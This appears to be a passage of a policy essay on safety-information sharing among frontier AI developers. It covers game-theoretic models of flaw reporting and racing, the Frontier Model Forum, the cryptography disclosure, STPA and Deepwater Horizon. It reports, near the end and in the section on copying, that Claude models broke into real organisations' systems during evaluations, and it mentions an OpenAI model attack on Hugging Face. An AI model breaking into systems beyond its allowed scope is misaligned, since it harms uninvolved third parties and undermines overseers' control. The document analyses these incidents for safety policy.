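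A different formula for the probability of a breach gives the opposite result. A company that receives help cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company is still better off, because it saves more on security than it loses through the added risk. But if much of the damage from a breach falls on outsiders, they bear the added risk and get none of the savings.

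As with spillovers in joint research, both companies also spend too little when they decide separately. In the earlier example of two identical companies, with a loss of 432 and a breach formula that Gordon and colleagues use in a footnote, each company spends 6.7 and has a 1.4% chance of a breach when they set their budgets separately. If they set their budgets together, each spends 7.8 and the chance falls to about 1.1%.

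So far, the sharing itself has been compulsory. Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies will share nothing if they can choose how much to share. The table shows why for the same two companies, here called A and B.

| | B shares half | B shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A shares half | A spends 6.7, B spends 6.7 | A spends 10, B spends 5 |
| A shares nothing | A spends 5, B spends 10 | A spends 10, B spends 10 |

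Sharing costs A nothing directly, but B responds to A's help by doing less security work of its own, which leaves B with less to pass back. If A withholds, B has to spend 10, and A benefits from half of that. In this table, withholding never raises A's costs, and it lowers them whenever B shares.

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly may do better. A saves about 1.7 by withholding a report once, but spends 3.3 more in every later round if B then stops sharing for good. That threat would be enough to keep A sharing if A expected the relationship to last, but it works only if B notices the missing report. B can't easily do that, particularly when it doesn't know that A found a flaw.

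Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, and paying each a fixed sum in return. A company would then treat its partners' losses as its own and want to warn them. Someone would have to verify every loss and calculate how many losses would occur if everyone behaved well. For dangerous AI models, the charge would also leave out the people most at risk, because it covers harm to members but not to the public.

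### How rivalry changes the result

The 2003 model leaves out competition for customers. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that close rivals can share more than distant ones, even though close rivals have the most to gain from each other's trouble.

In the model, two companies sell competing products. Each chooses how much to invest in security and how much of its security information to share, and then both set their prices. Sharing has a "leakage cost", because news of a breach may reach the public and drive customers away. But it also makes the rival's product safer, so customers are more willing to buy it and the rival can raise its price. The company that shared can then charge more too.

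A simplified version gives a formula. Let *t* be each company's investment in security, *d* the strength of the boost that shared information gives to demand for the rival's product, and *ks*² the sales a company loses through leakage if it shares a fraction *s*. Let *D* be the fraction of customers who would go to the rival if the company raised its price, out of all those it would lose. If *t* is fixed and the rival gains no customers from a leak, each company shares

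*s* = *D* × *dt* / (4*k*).

With *dt* and *k* both equal to 1, distant competitors with *D* = 0.2 share 5% of their information, while close rivals with *D* = 0.8 share 20%. Companies in unrelated markets would share nothing, since they gain nothing when the other raises its price. All of these amounts are too low, since two companies that set the level jointly would each share 50%. Gal-Or and Ghose find that even this joint choice is generally below the best level for companies and customers together, because the companies ignore part of the customers' gain.

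In this model, a company that learns more from its rival also invests more in security, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model it invests less. The difference comes from demand, because safer products bring in more sales. Larger companies share more, and a company that commits first can lead the second to share too. This would favour an arrangement like the FMF's, in which a few very large developers went first and others may join later.

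The result reverses in some conditions. If news of flaws makes customers distrust the whole industry, so that *d* is negative, nobody shares. Companies also have less reason to share if the information makes it cheaper for a rival to serve each additional customer, because the rival may then cut its price. AI companies have such costs. For example, a filter that checks every answer for dangerous content uses computing power each time, so a discovery that makes the filter cheaper would lower the cost of every query.

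It is also doubtful that the main result applies to AI, because the companies' gain depends on customers knowing about the cooperation and trusting the products more. Customers can't see what passes through a confidential channel, so *d* may be close to zero for most of the FMF's exchanges. The model also doesn't include a race. In Gan's model, a month's delay to one developer improves the others' chances of winning the prize, which gives them a reason to let a rival discover a serious flaw late. And if sharing works by letting both companies raise their prices, customers pay for part of the benefit. Gal-Or and Ghose still find that society gains overall, provided the companies do not use their meetings to agree on prices.

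### Two labs with the same flaw

Suppose Lab A discovers a jailbreak that makes its model give usable instructions for a biological attack, and fixes the flaw. Lab B does not know that its own model has the same flaw. If B leaves it unfixed, there is a 30% chance that somebody will exploit it within six months, which would cost B $20 million and the public $100 million. If A reported the flaw to B, B could fix it for $1 million.

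B would gain $5 million on average from the warning, since it would avoid an expected loss of $6 million. The public would avoid an expected loss of $30 million. For A, the calculation might look like this:

| Effect on A of warning B | Expected value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Staff time to write the report | −0.2 |
| 5% chance that the report leaks, costing A $10 million | −0.5 |
| Avoided harm to A from public alarm about AI after an attack (30% of $4 million) | +1.2 |
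| Lost chance to win B's customers after an attack (30% of $3 million) | −0.9 |
| Total | −0.4 |

A would stay silent to save $0.4 million, although its silence would cost everyone else $35 million. With less rivalry, A would speak up. For example, if no customers would move from B to A after an attack, A would gain $0.5 million by speaking up.

The FMF's protections affect the second row. If confidentiality reduced the chance of a leak from 5% to 1%, A would break even, and a small additional motive, such as the staff's wish to prevent an attack, would be enough for A to share. The protections are therefore worth having even though they don't require anyone to share. They would help much less if A's own flaw was still open or had already harmed people, because a leak would then cost A far more than $10 million.

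The prospect of receiving reports in return could matter more. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it. If A expects to lose access to B's future warnings, each of which might save it $5 million, it has ample reason to send this one. But a lab could satisfy such a rule by sending a few harmless reports and withholding the embarrassing ones. The rule would need a quality standard for reports, and someone with access to a lab's internal records to check that it was reporting its serious flaws.

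Free-riding begins once the warnings become reliable. If lab B expects lab A to find most jailbreaks, B might close one of its own testing teams. This saves B money and does little harm when A's team would have found the same flaws, but neither lab learns about the flaws that only B's team would have caught.

If A waits three months to warn B, and attackers are equally likely to strike at any time, there is a 16% chance that someone has already exploited B's model when the report arrives. More than half of the risk falls in those three months, so an exchange could eventually deliver every report and still prevent less than half of the harm. The missing figures on delay therefore matter as much as the missing counts.

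### Reports of model copying

The best-known use of the FMF channel protects the members' own business. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that, in April 2026, the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) repeated Bloomberg's account without adding a source.

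In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model a huge number of questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is called "adversarial" when an outsider does it in violation of the teacher model's terms of service. The outsider might spread the questions over thousands of accounts at several companies, so that no single company sees anything unusual. If one company recognises the pattern and shares the details, the others can look for it in their own records.

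In testimony to a US House committee in June 2026, the Forum's executive director gave members' safety argument for treating this as a hazard (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He argued that a student model acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. Hackers working for a foreign state could use such a model against the United States, and if its makers release it openly, any criminal can use it without a filter.

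The argument has some merit, since a model trained on another model's answers does not acquire the safeguards that the developer added outside the original. But copying would worry the companies even if the new model were perfectly safe, because it lets a competitor offer similar abilities without paying for the research. The agreement allows members to use threat information "solely for safety and security purposes", and in this case an outsider could hardly distinguish those purposes from commercial ones.

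Sharing is easy here for the reasons set out in the models. All three companies suffer from the same outside competitor, so helping a rival does little harm to any of them. In the table for lab A, the row for lost customers would change sign, because a copier that succeeds against B can take customers from A as well. A company also risks little embarrassment by reporting that others want to copy its product. The exchange shows that fierce rivals can share useful intelligence through the channel, but it is weak evidence that a company would use the same channel to admit that its own model had helped somebody build a weapon.

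### The cryptography statement

Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure, during tests of models they had not yet released. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed the findings in a joint statement on 5 December 2026, explaining that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They described the findings as no immediate threat to the public and wrote that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share the weaknesses. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

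OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government first about the cryptography flaws they found, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they named no algorithm and that neither company will publish its methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

This order makes sense because a company can't recall a published method for breaking encryption, and banks, hospitals and governments need time to replace what they use. Early notice gives them that time, provided they learn what to replace. They can follow the advice to move to the new standards without knowing the flaw.

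But secrecy also caused problems. On 2 December, three federal bodies jointly announced that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a notice of its own, called them "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Readers lacked the facts to reconcile the two. The companies and the government coordinated their statements only after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

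Two companies found the weaknesses independently. If both did so within a few months using their newest models, a third developer may soon do the same, and the joint statement notes that American labs are not the only ones. Keeping the weaknesses secret therefore probably gives defenders some months rather than years.

Anthropic handled an earlier discovery more openly. One of its researchers developed an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, with help from its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the full attack in July with a notice to NIST's public mailing list. This let the designers check the work and other cryptographers learn from it. The different treatment makes sense if HAWK protected little real traffic, whereas the December weaknesses affect cryptography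 in current use.

In both cases the flaws were in other people's mathematics, so no company had to admit a fault of its own, and finding them advertised how capable the companies' models had become. The December statement is good evidence that two rivals will give up the publicity of publishing in full when the danger is large, and that they can agree on what to tell the public. It is no evidence of how quickly either warned the other, because they withheld the dates.

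OpenAI provided a better example of sharing embarrassing news, though outside any consortium, when it reported in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But the breach had already alarmed technology and government leaders, so OpenAI had little left to hide. The most telling reports would be about near misses that no victim or journalist knew about. The FMF could publish how many of its members' reports concern such events without revealing who sent them.

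### Whether outsiders should be let in

The Frontier Model Forum favors a closed group because it believes companies will speak frankly only if they do not expect a report to bring a fine, a lawsuit or a lost customer. A small group of known safety teams is also less likely to leak a working jailbreak than a list with hundreds of subscribers. Meserole asked Congress to clarify what companies may share under competition and export law, and when the public could gain access to information that a company had volunteered to the government. He also urged lawmakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. New institutions take time to earn trust, but the Forum runs one of the channels that would benefit from this advice.

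A closed group leaves out others who need the warning. If a third lab outside the group has the same flaw as labs A and B, attackers can turn to its model once A and B have fixed theirs, and the public still faces the full danger from that model. Small companies with few testers are the least likely to find the flaw on their own. The Forum's planned trial with non-member frontier companies would reduce this gap but would not reach the many firms that adapt freely available models.

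A strict rule of reciprocity discourages free-riding among large developers, but it could further disadvantage small ones. A start-up with two safety engineers may have nothing to offer in return. Members could exempt reports of severe flaws from the rule and send them to every developer likely to have the same problem.

Outsiders can also correct the group's mistakes. Employees of six competing companies may share the same assumptions about which flaws are serious, and all of them benefit if the public hears little about AI failures. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, therefore propose sending information about risks, near misses and safeguards to independent experts and government bodies as well as to other developers. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, such as plans for training new models. They admit that some safety information is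 also commercially sensitive. For instance, a method for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and an improvement to the product.

Different parts of a report can go to different recipients. Belfield (2025) suggests in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that a company could tell the public whether its security meets its commitments and give its government the details of how it protects its models. Publishing commercially sensitive facts, or giving them to a government, should raise fewer competition-law concerns than passing them privately to a few rivals.

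Flaw reports could follow a similar pattern. Affected developers would get the working jailbreak at once. A government institute would get it too, along with the names of the companies that had been told and the dates of their repairs. The public would learn the type of flaw and the number of companies affected once all of them had repaired it, or after a fixed period if some had not. The deadline would give slow companies a reason to hurry, but publication would also give attackers a hint about any model still unrepaired. That risk seems acceptable for a jailbreak that engineers can fix in a few weeks, but a deadline of a few months would be reckless for a weakness in encryption that takes years to replace.

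## What developers know of each other's progress

A developer that reports a flaw helps its rivals repair their own models, while information about its progress affects how hard they race. Members of a consortium may share both kinds of information at once, for example when a company lets a partner test an unreleased model or reports that the model has a dangerous capability.

Knowing a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. A developer that wrongly believes it is behind may skip safety tests to catch up with a rival that poses no threat. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein, who regretted supporting the US atomic bomb project, as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But a developer that learns its rival is only weeks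 behind may skip tests that it had planned to run.

It also matters whether a developer reveals its progress or its methods. A test score shows rivals how far along the developer is, while a training method helps them catch up.

### Warnings that reveal progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a warning that proves a danger but contains no direct information about progress. A rival can still infer that the developer issuing it is probably advanced, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. Proof of the danger makes the rival less willing to speed up, but the suspicion that it is falling behind makes it more willing. In a numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings. Advanced developers have the most to lose when a rival speeds up, so only 18% of those with evidence of a danger issue a warning, compared with 28% of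 less advanced developers with such evidence.

Ding then adds a confidential channel, hidden from the rival, to people who can defend against the danger, such as maintainers of vulnerable software. Advanced developers send about a third of their reports this way, and the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Reporting then reduces the risk of an accident more than six times as much as it did without the channel. The numbers are invented, but the result suggests a weakness in the Frontier Model Forum's channel, which keeps reports from the public but delivers them to the sender's competitors.

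In this model, even public warnings lower the risk if a developer issues them only to prevent an accident that would also hurt it, because it would stay silent if it expected the rival's reaction to outweigh the benefit. A large outside reward for reporting can reverse this result, because developers then issue warnings that do more harm than good.

Real rivals react to news of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The effect of safety warnings is harder to establish. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records do not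 show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

### A race that the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument for keeping rivals ignorant of each other's progress. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' caution does not affect the risk.

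A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The winner's caution depends on what the teams know, and it can never exceed 1:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, *s* = *μ*/(*en*).
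- If each team knows only its own capability, *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If every capability is public, *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second team.

The last formula is easiest to understand at an enmity of 1. The second team then gains nothing from a rival's success, so it would give up all caution for a chance to win. To stay ahead of such a reckless rival, the leader must keep its caution no greater than its lead. With lower enmity, the second team is less willing to risk a disaster, so the leader can be more careful.

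The formulas give these average probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Range of capability | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's progress, including their own, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting corners would make it win. Developers cannot return to that state once they have tested their own models, so the useful comparison for a consortium is between the last two columns.

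When teams know only their own capability, a strong team is careful, and a weak, reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a very strong team becomes reckless if a rival is close in capability. Such close races remain fairly common even when capabilities vary widely. With two teams whose capabilities already vary widely, doubling the range of capabilities cuts the risk to a quarter if capabilities are private, but only to about half if they are public.

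The last row of the table is an exception. Openness is safer when enmity is low and the range of capability is narrow. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more in such cases and to keep their knowledge private when capability matters more or enmity is higher. They add that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

### How a close race and a lopsided race respond

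Suppose two developers have an enmity of 1, their capabilities can range from 0 to 2, and the leader's capability is 1.6. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a caution of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20% regardless of its rival's capability.

A consortium now publishes both developers' capabilities. If the rival's is 1.5, the leader sees that it is only 0.1 ahead and cuts its caution to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%. If the rival's is 0.4, the leader can take full care and still win, so the risk falls to zero. Disclosure therefore makes the close race much more dangerous and the lopsided race safe, although the leader is equally capable in both.

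The 90% figure depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. If luck also affects who wins, the developers gain less from giving up so much caution.

### When luck helps decide the winner

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of Armstrong and colleagues' model but let a weaker competitor win by luck. They write about states racing for a military technology, though the same equations can describe companies. With *k*₁ and *k*₂ as the two scores, the probability that the first competitor wins is

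e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a competitor's score affects its chance of winning. When *m* is 0, each competitor has an even chance whatever its score. When *m* is 4, a lead of 0.1 gives a 60% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 88%. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches 100%, as in the original model, where the leader always wins.

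For two equal competitors with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, these equations give a caution of 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1. At a decisiveness (*m*) of 20, each chooses a caution of 0.1. At 2 or below, each chooses full caution, because being less careful would raise its chance of winning too little to justify the danger. The table uses a decisiveness of 4 for the two races above.

| Leader's and rival's capability | Private, highest score wins | Public, highest score wins | Public, with luck |
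|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.5 | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 9% |

Luck makes the close race safer because both developers remain about half as cautious as they could be. It makes the lopsided race slightly more dangerous because, although the leader is still fully cautious, its weak rival chooses a caution of only 0.29 and wins about one time in eight.

Across all possible pairs, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities are riskier than private ones only when the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities become riskier above a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. As decisiveness falls, competitors that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, while those that know only their own adjust slowly. Knowing nobody's capability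 is still never riskier than knowing only one's own.

The paper also lets the loser's caution affect the risk, for example because both sides run dangerous tests before one wins. This change raises the risk whether capabilities are unknown, private or public, because each competitor bears a smaller share of the harm from its own carelessness. If both sides' caution counts equally and nobody knows any capability, the level of caution they choose can fall by 45% at an enmity of 0.9. Counting the loser's caution fits AI better than the original assumption, since a developer in second place can also lose control of a model. It does not explain why openness becomes safer, which depends on luck.

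The paper illustrates the effects of information with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A verified count might have prevented some of that rush. But the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close rival, led President Eisenhower to prioritise a satellite programme he had let proceed slowly. The examples make it plausible that information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up, but they are clearer evidence that governments sped up than that they cut corners on safety.

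In a summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading AI companies published results on capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what the original model predicts. They tentatively conclude that openness helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and caution against relying on any single model, including their own. AI may have left that early stage since they wrote. Nobody has measured how decisive the present race is. Gan's scenario assumes that luck still matters a great deal even when one developer is a year ahead.

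### When the laggard catches up

Shared methods can change the developers' positions as well as their beliefs. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) asks whether a race is safer when the weaker side catches up. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology and decide at each step whether to deploy it or wait. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs a high risk of disaster. With more knowledge, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely.

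A simplified case shows how the laggard decides. Suppose it expects to lose if it waits. A disaster costs it 1, and losing costs it *e*. Deploying now would end the race with probability *w*, including an 11% chance of disaster. If the attempt fails, the laggard loses anyway. Its expected loss from deploying is 0.11 + (1 − *w*)*e*, compared with *e* from waiting, so it deploys if

*we* > 0.11.

If *w* is 0.5 and enmity is 0.6, the laggard deploys despite an 11% risk of disaster. If it then learns enough to deploy an equally powerful version with only a 1% risk, catching up makes it less dangerous, provided that it does not switch to a stronger and riskier version. If enmity is 0.2, the laggard would refuse the 11% risk but accept the 1% risk, so catching up makes it more dangerous. Catching up also makes it more dangerous at high enmity if the laggard is initially too weak for the gamble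 to be worthwhile.

In a preliminary draft of the full model, Stafford and colleagues find a similar condition. The race is safer when the two states are level only if the product of enmity and the weaker version's effectiveness is high enough. This holds when the version a state understands well is safe enough and the risk of its most powerful version is neither too low nor too high. Under these conditions, helping a frustrated and fairly capable laggard can reduce the danger, and so can helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating either as a general policy and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

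This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that close races are the most dangerous. The results differ because competitors in the newer model can wait and learn. A competitor that has caught up may expect to win later with a safer system, so it has less reason to gamble now.

### If developers published every finding

Gan considers a much more radical form of openness, in which every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. They then all work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead. This removes the contest for the prize that drives most of the racing in Gan's main scenario.

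It also removes the hazard externality. If one of three developers raises the share of computing power it spends on capability research by three percentage points, the average share rises by one point, and all three reach the end of the takeoff period earlier by the same amount. The developer gains only because all three arrive earlier, and it faces all the hazard that its research adds to the shared path. It therefore stops raising its share where the value of a month of delay equals the discount rate, *V* = *r*, as it would under a common rule, and the average research share falls to the same 0.06%.

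In this model, publication would not speed up research. Developers could build on each other's work, but they would do less research themselves because they all prefer the same slow pace. This result depends on leaving out the revenue they could earn from better AI models along the way. Gan presents it as a benchmark and gives three reasons why real publication falls short of it.

A developer that publishes late keeps a head start on its own discoveries. Under Gan's assumed numbers, a six-month lead over two equally matched rivals raises its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%, so some of the competition returns.

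A developer can publish some findings and keep its best ones secret. It has the most reason to do this when everyone else publishes, because even a small secret advance would then put it ahead. Outsiders cannot tell from a company's publications what it has left out, so full openness would require inspection, just as a limit on research would.

Published findings also reach developers in other countries, which may use them without publishing anything in return. Gan's model does not include these developers. A consortium could restrict the findings to its domestic members, but it would then have to prevent leaks. Companies that already work together to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models would be very unlikely to agree to share their research methods with those competitors.

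### What a consortium could disclose, and to whom

If Armstrong and colleagues are right, fierce rivals should not learn one another's positions. A consortium could not hide a close race by announcing only large leads, because members would infer it from the silence. It would therefore have to choose between secrecy and openness before it knew the positions. It should choose openness if the rivals have little enmity and similar capabilities.

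Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' assumptions, members should see each other's test scores while progress is hard to predict, but not once small leads decide the race. The scores should come from an independent tester, since a developer may exaggerate its progress, as Khrushchev did with Soviet missiles. However, members would remember the last scores they saw, and a decision to stop sharing them would suggest that small leads had begun to decide the race.

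Sharing methods requires more care than sharing scores. Under Stafford and colleagues' assumptions, a consortium should share methods with a laggard only if the laggard would otherwise deploy something dangerous. If it mistakenly shares them with a laggard that would have waited, it creates the danger it meant to prevent. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous technology in return. Whether the deal holds depends on how far the laggard is behind.

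Gan's result supports sharing capability findings with every competitor at once, including foreign ones. It may not apply when developers publish selectively, because they may still race on the work they withhold.

If Ding's assumptions hold, developers should send evidence of a dangerous capability to people who can protect against it, through a channel that rivals cannot observe. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could send such evidence to a government institute, which would tell the other developers what to test or fix without revealing whose model had the capability or how strong it was. Rivals might still guess the source, because there are only a few frontier developers.

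A government institute or auditor could also receive test scores without making the race worse in any of these models, as long as it didn't share them with competitors. But if the scores stayed secret, a developer that wrongly believed it was behind would not find out. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment cannot show which effect is stronger, because they varied the risk of a setback, not what players knew about each other.

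The answer may also change if developers agree to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that hidden internal capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a developer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An auditor could partly address this problem by telling developers whether they were all within an agreed limit, without revealing each one's exact position.

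## Hazards that arise between partners building one system

When companies build, host or test a system together, rather than only exchanging flaw reports or test scores, each depends on work that it did not do and often cannot inspect. This dependence creates interface hazards, which neither partner may notice in its own part. In 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' computers during tests that it and its testing partner had both believed were cut off from the internet.

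### How partners lose track of a hazard

Partners may leave it unclear who has to act. Suppose one company trains a chatbot's model and another runs the chatbot for a bank. One night the chatbot starts giving customers the details of other people's accounts. Only the operator can see the conversations, but it needs the developer's consent to take the model offline, which the developer could do at once. The leak continues until morning even though both companies have done what their contract requires.

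Partners under contract may also fail to warn each other about hazards. An engineer who finds a fault in a partner's component may have to ask a lawyer before mentioning it, because the message could become evidence in a dispute over who pays. A company may also send the test data its contract requires without explaining that the results are bad.

A second check can make partners less careful. Suppose two teams review the same code, and each would catch 90% of serious errors if it worked alone. If both work as hard as they would alone and miss errors independently, only 1% get through. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, 16% get through, more than the 10% that one team working alone would miss.

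These hazards can arise between any two partners, and the number of pairs grows from three with three partners to 190 with twenty, though most of those 190 pairs will never exchange work directly.

### Tracing hazards with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards before they cause harm. The safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex systems such as aircraft, where an accident can happen even though no part has broken. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI and argues that most existing methods miss hazards that come from connections between components, because they cover only one component at a time, such as the training data or the model.

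The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses that they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They also draw a boundary around the parts of the system that somebody in the project can control.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, a company or a program. It sends control actions, such as "start the test", and receives feedback about what happened. It decides by its process model, meaning what it believes about the thing it controls.
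3. They ask how each control action could become unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, gives four possibilities: nobody takes the action, somebody takes it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or too short a time.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, for instance because feedback is missing or a controller's process model is wrong, and turn the answers into safety requirements.

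Suppose a model maker hires an outside tester to test how well an unreleased model can hack. The tests run on a cloud host's machines, with the model's filters against cyberattacks switched off so the tester can see its full ability. The loss to prevent is damage to other people's computers, and the hazard is that a model without filters can reach the open internet.

| Control action | How it could become unsafe | Feedback that may be missing |
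|---|---|---|
| Host closes the network | It closes the network on the wrong machines | A trial connection from the test machines, which should fail |
| Host keeps the network closed | It reopens the network for maintenance during a test | A notice to the tester before any change |
| Tester starts a test | It starts before the host has closed the network | The host's confirmation |
| Tester stops a test | It stops the test hours after the model has reached the internet | Alerts about outgoing traffic, which only the host sees |
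| Maker withdraws the model | It never does so | A direct line from the tester or host to someone on duty at the maker |

Suppose the host's staff close the network on the wrong machines, and the host, tester and maker then all act sensibly on what they believe. The tester starts the test believing that the network is closed, because the contract says so. The host's security staff see odd traffic but take it for part of a hacking exercise. The maker sees nothing until the tester's report arrives a week later.

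The analysis leads to requirements that no single company would have written for itself. The tester's software should try to reach the internet before every test and not start the test if it connects. The host's alerts should go to all three companies, each of which should be able to stop the test without asking the others.

Mylius found that the published safety frameworks of frontier developers mention expert workshops and internal discussions but describe no systematic method of this kind. There is some evidence that STPA is worth the effort. In a pilot at Google that Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google judged in hindsight that the same analysis, done at the outset, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but this estimate concerns service failures. Rismani and colleagues tried the method on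 three AI systems, including an insulin pump controller, and found that it needed some adaptation. Neither paper compared the accident rates of projects that used STPA with those of projects that did not. The method also depends on a complete diagram, so analysts who leave out the cloud host will not find the host's mistakes.

### Test results at Deepwater Horizon

The best-documented case of test results getting lost between contractors comes from oil drilling. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and explosions on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers. BP was in charge of the well. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well.

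President Obama's national commission on the spill reported in January 2011 that two Halliburton laboratory tests in February 2010 had indicated that a similar cement mixture would be unstable. Halliburton had sent BP the data from one of the tests that March, inside a longer technical report. The commission's investigators found no sign that Halliburton had pointed out what the data meant, or that anyone at BP had asked.

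About a week before the blowout, Halliburton tested the cement recipe it planned to use, and the result was bad again. Halliburton apparently never gave BP this result. After the laboratory changed its procedure, another test indicated that the cement would be stable. Halliburton may have pumped the cement before that test was finished, and BP received the data only after the blowout.

In STPA's terms, BP's control action was to approve the cement and continue the work, and it needed feedback on whether the cement would hold. BP had one bad result without an explanation and apparently lacked the other two. Halliburton later said that the February tests had been preliminary. That may be fair, but BP's engineers could not consider that explanation because they didn't know there was anything to discuss.

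A second test on the rig could still have revealed the danger. On the last evening, BP and Transocean staff lowered the pressure in the well to see whether anything would flow in. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch when it should have stayed at zero. The crew found an explanation for the reading, looked at a different pipe where nothing flowed, and accepted the test as a success. Neither company had a written procedure for interpreting the test, and BP did not require its rig staff to call an engineer on shore about a confusing result.

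Transocean had also had a warning four months earlier, when gas entered a well under one of its rigs in the North Sea in much the same way. The company prepared a presentation and an advisory about it, but the commission found that neither had reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon. Three tests or events had signalled the danger, and each time the people who could have stopped the work either did not receive the signal or did not understand it. Better communication still might not have prevented the blowout, because the companies made several other mistakes.

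### The network that both partners thought was closed

Anthropic's 2026 incidents closely resemble the example with the host and the tester. Anthropic uses outside companies, including Irregular, to build some of its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic supplied the models without the filters used in its public products and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Irregular supplied the test environment, which did have internet access.

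Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and states that neither knew of it until late July. By then, three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real website, which would have been harmless on a closed network. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

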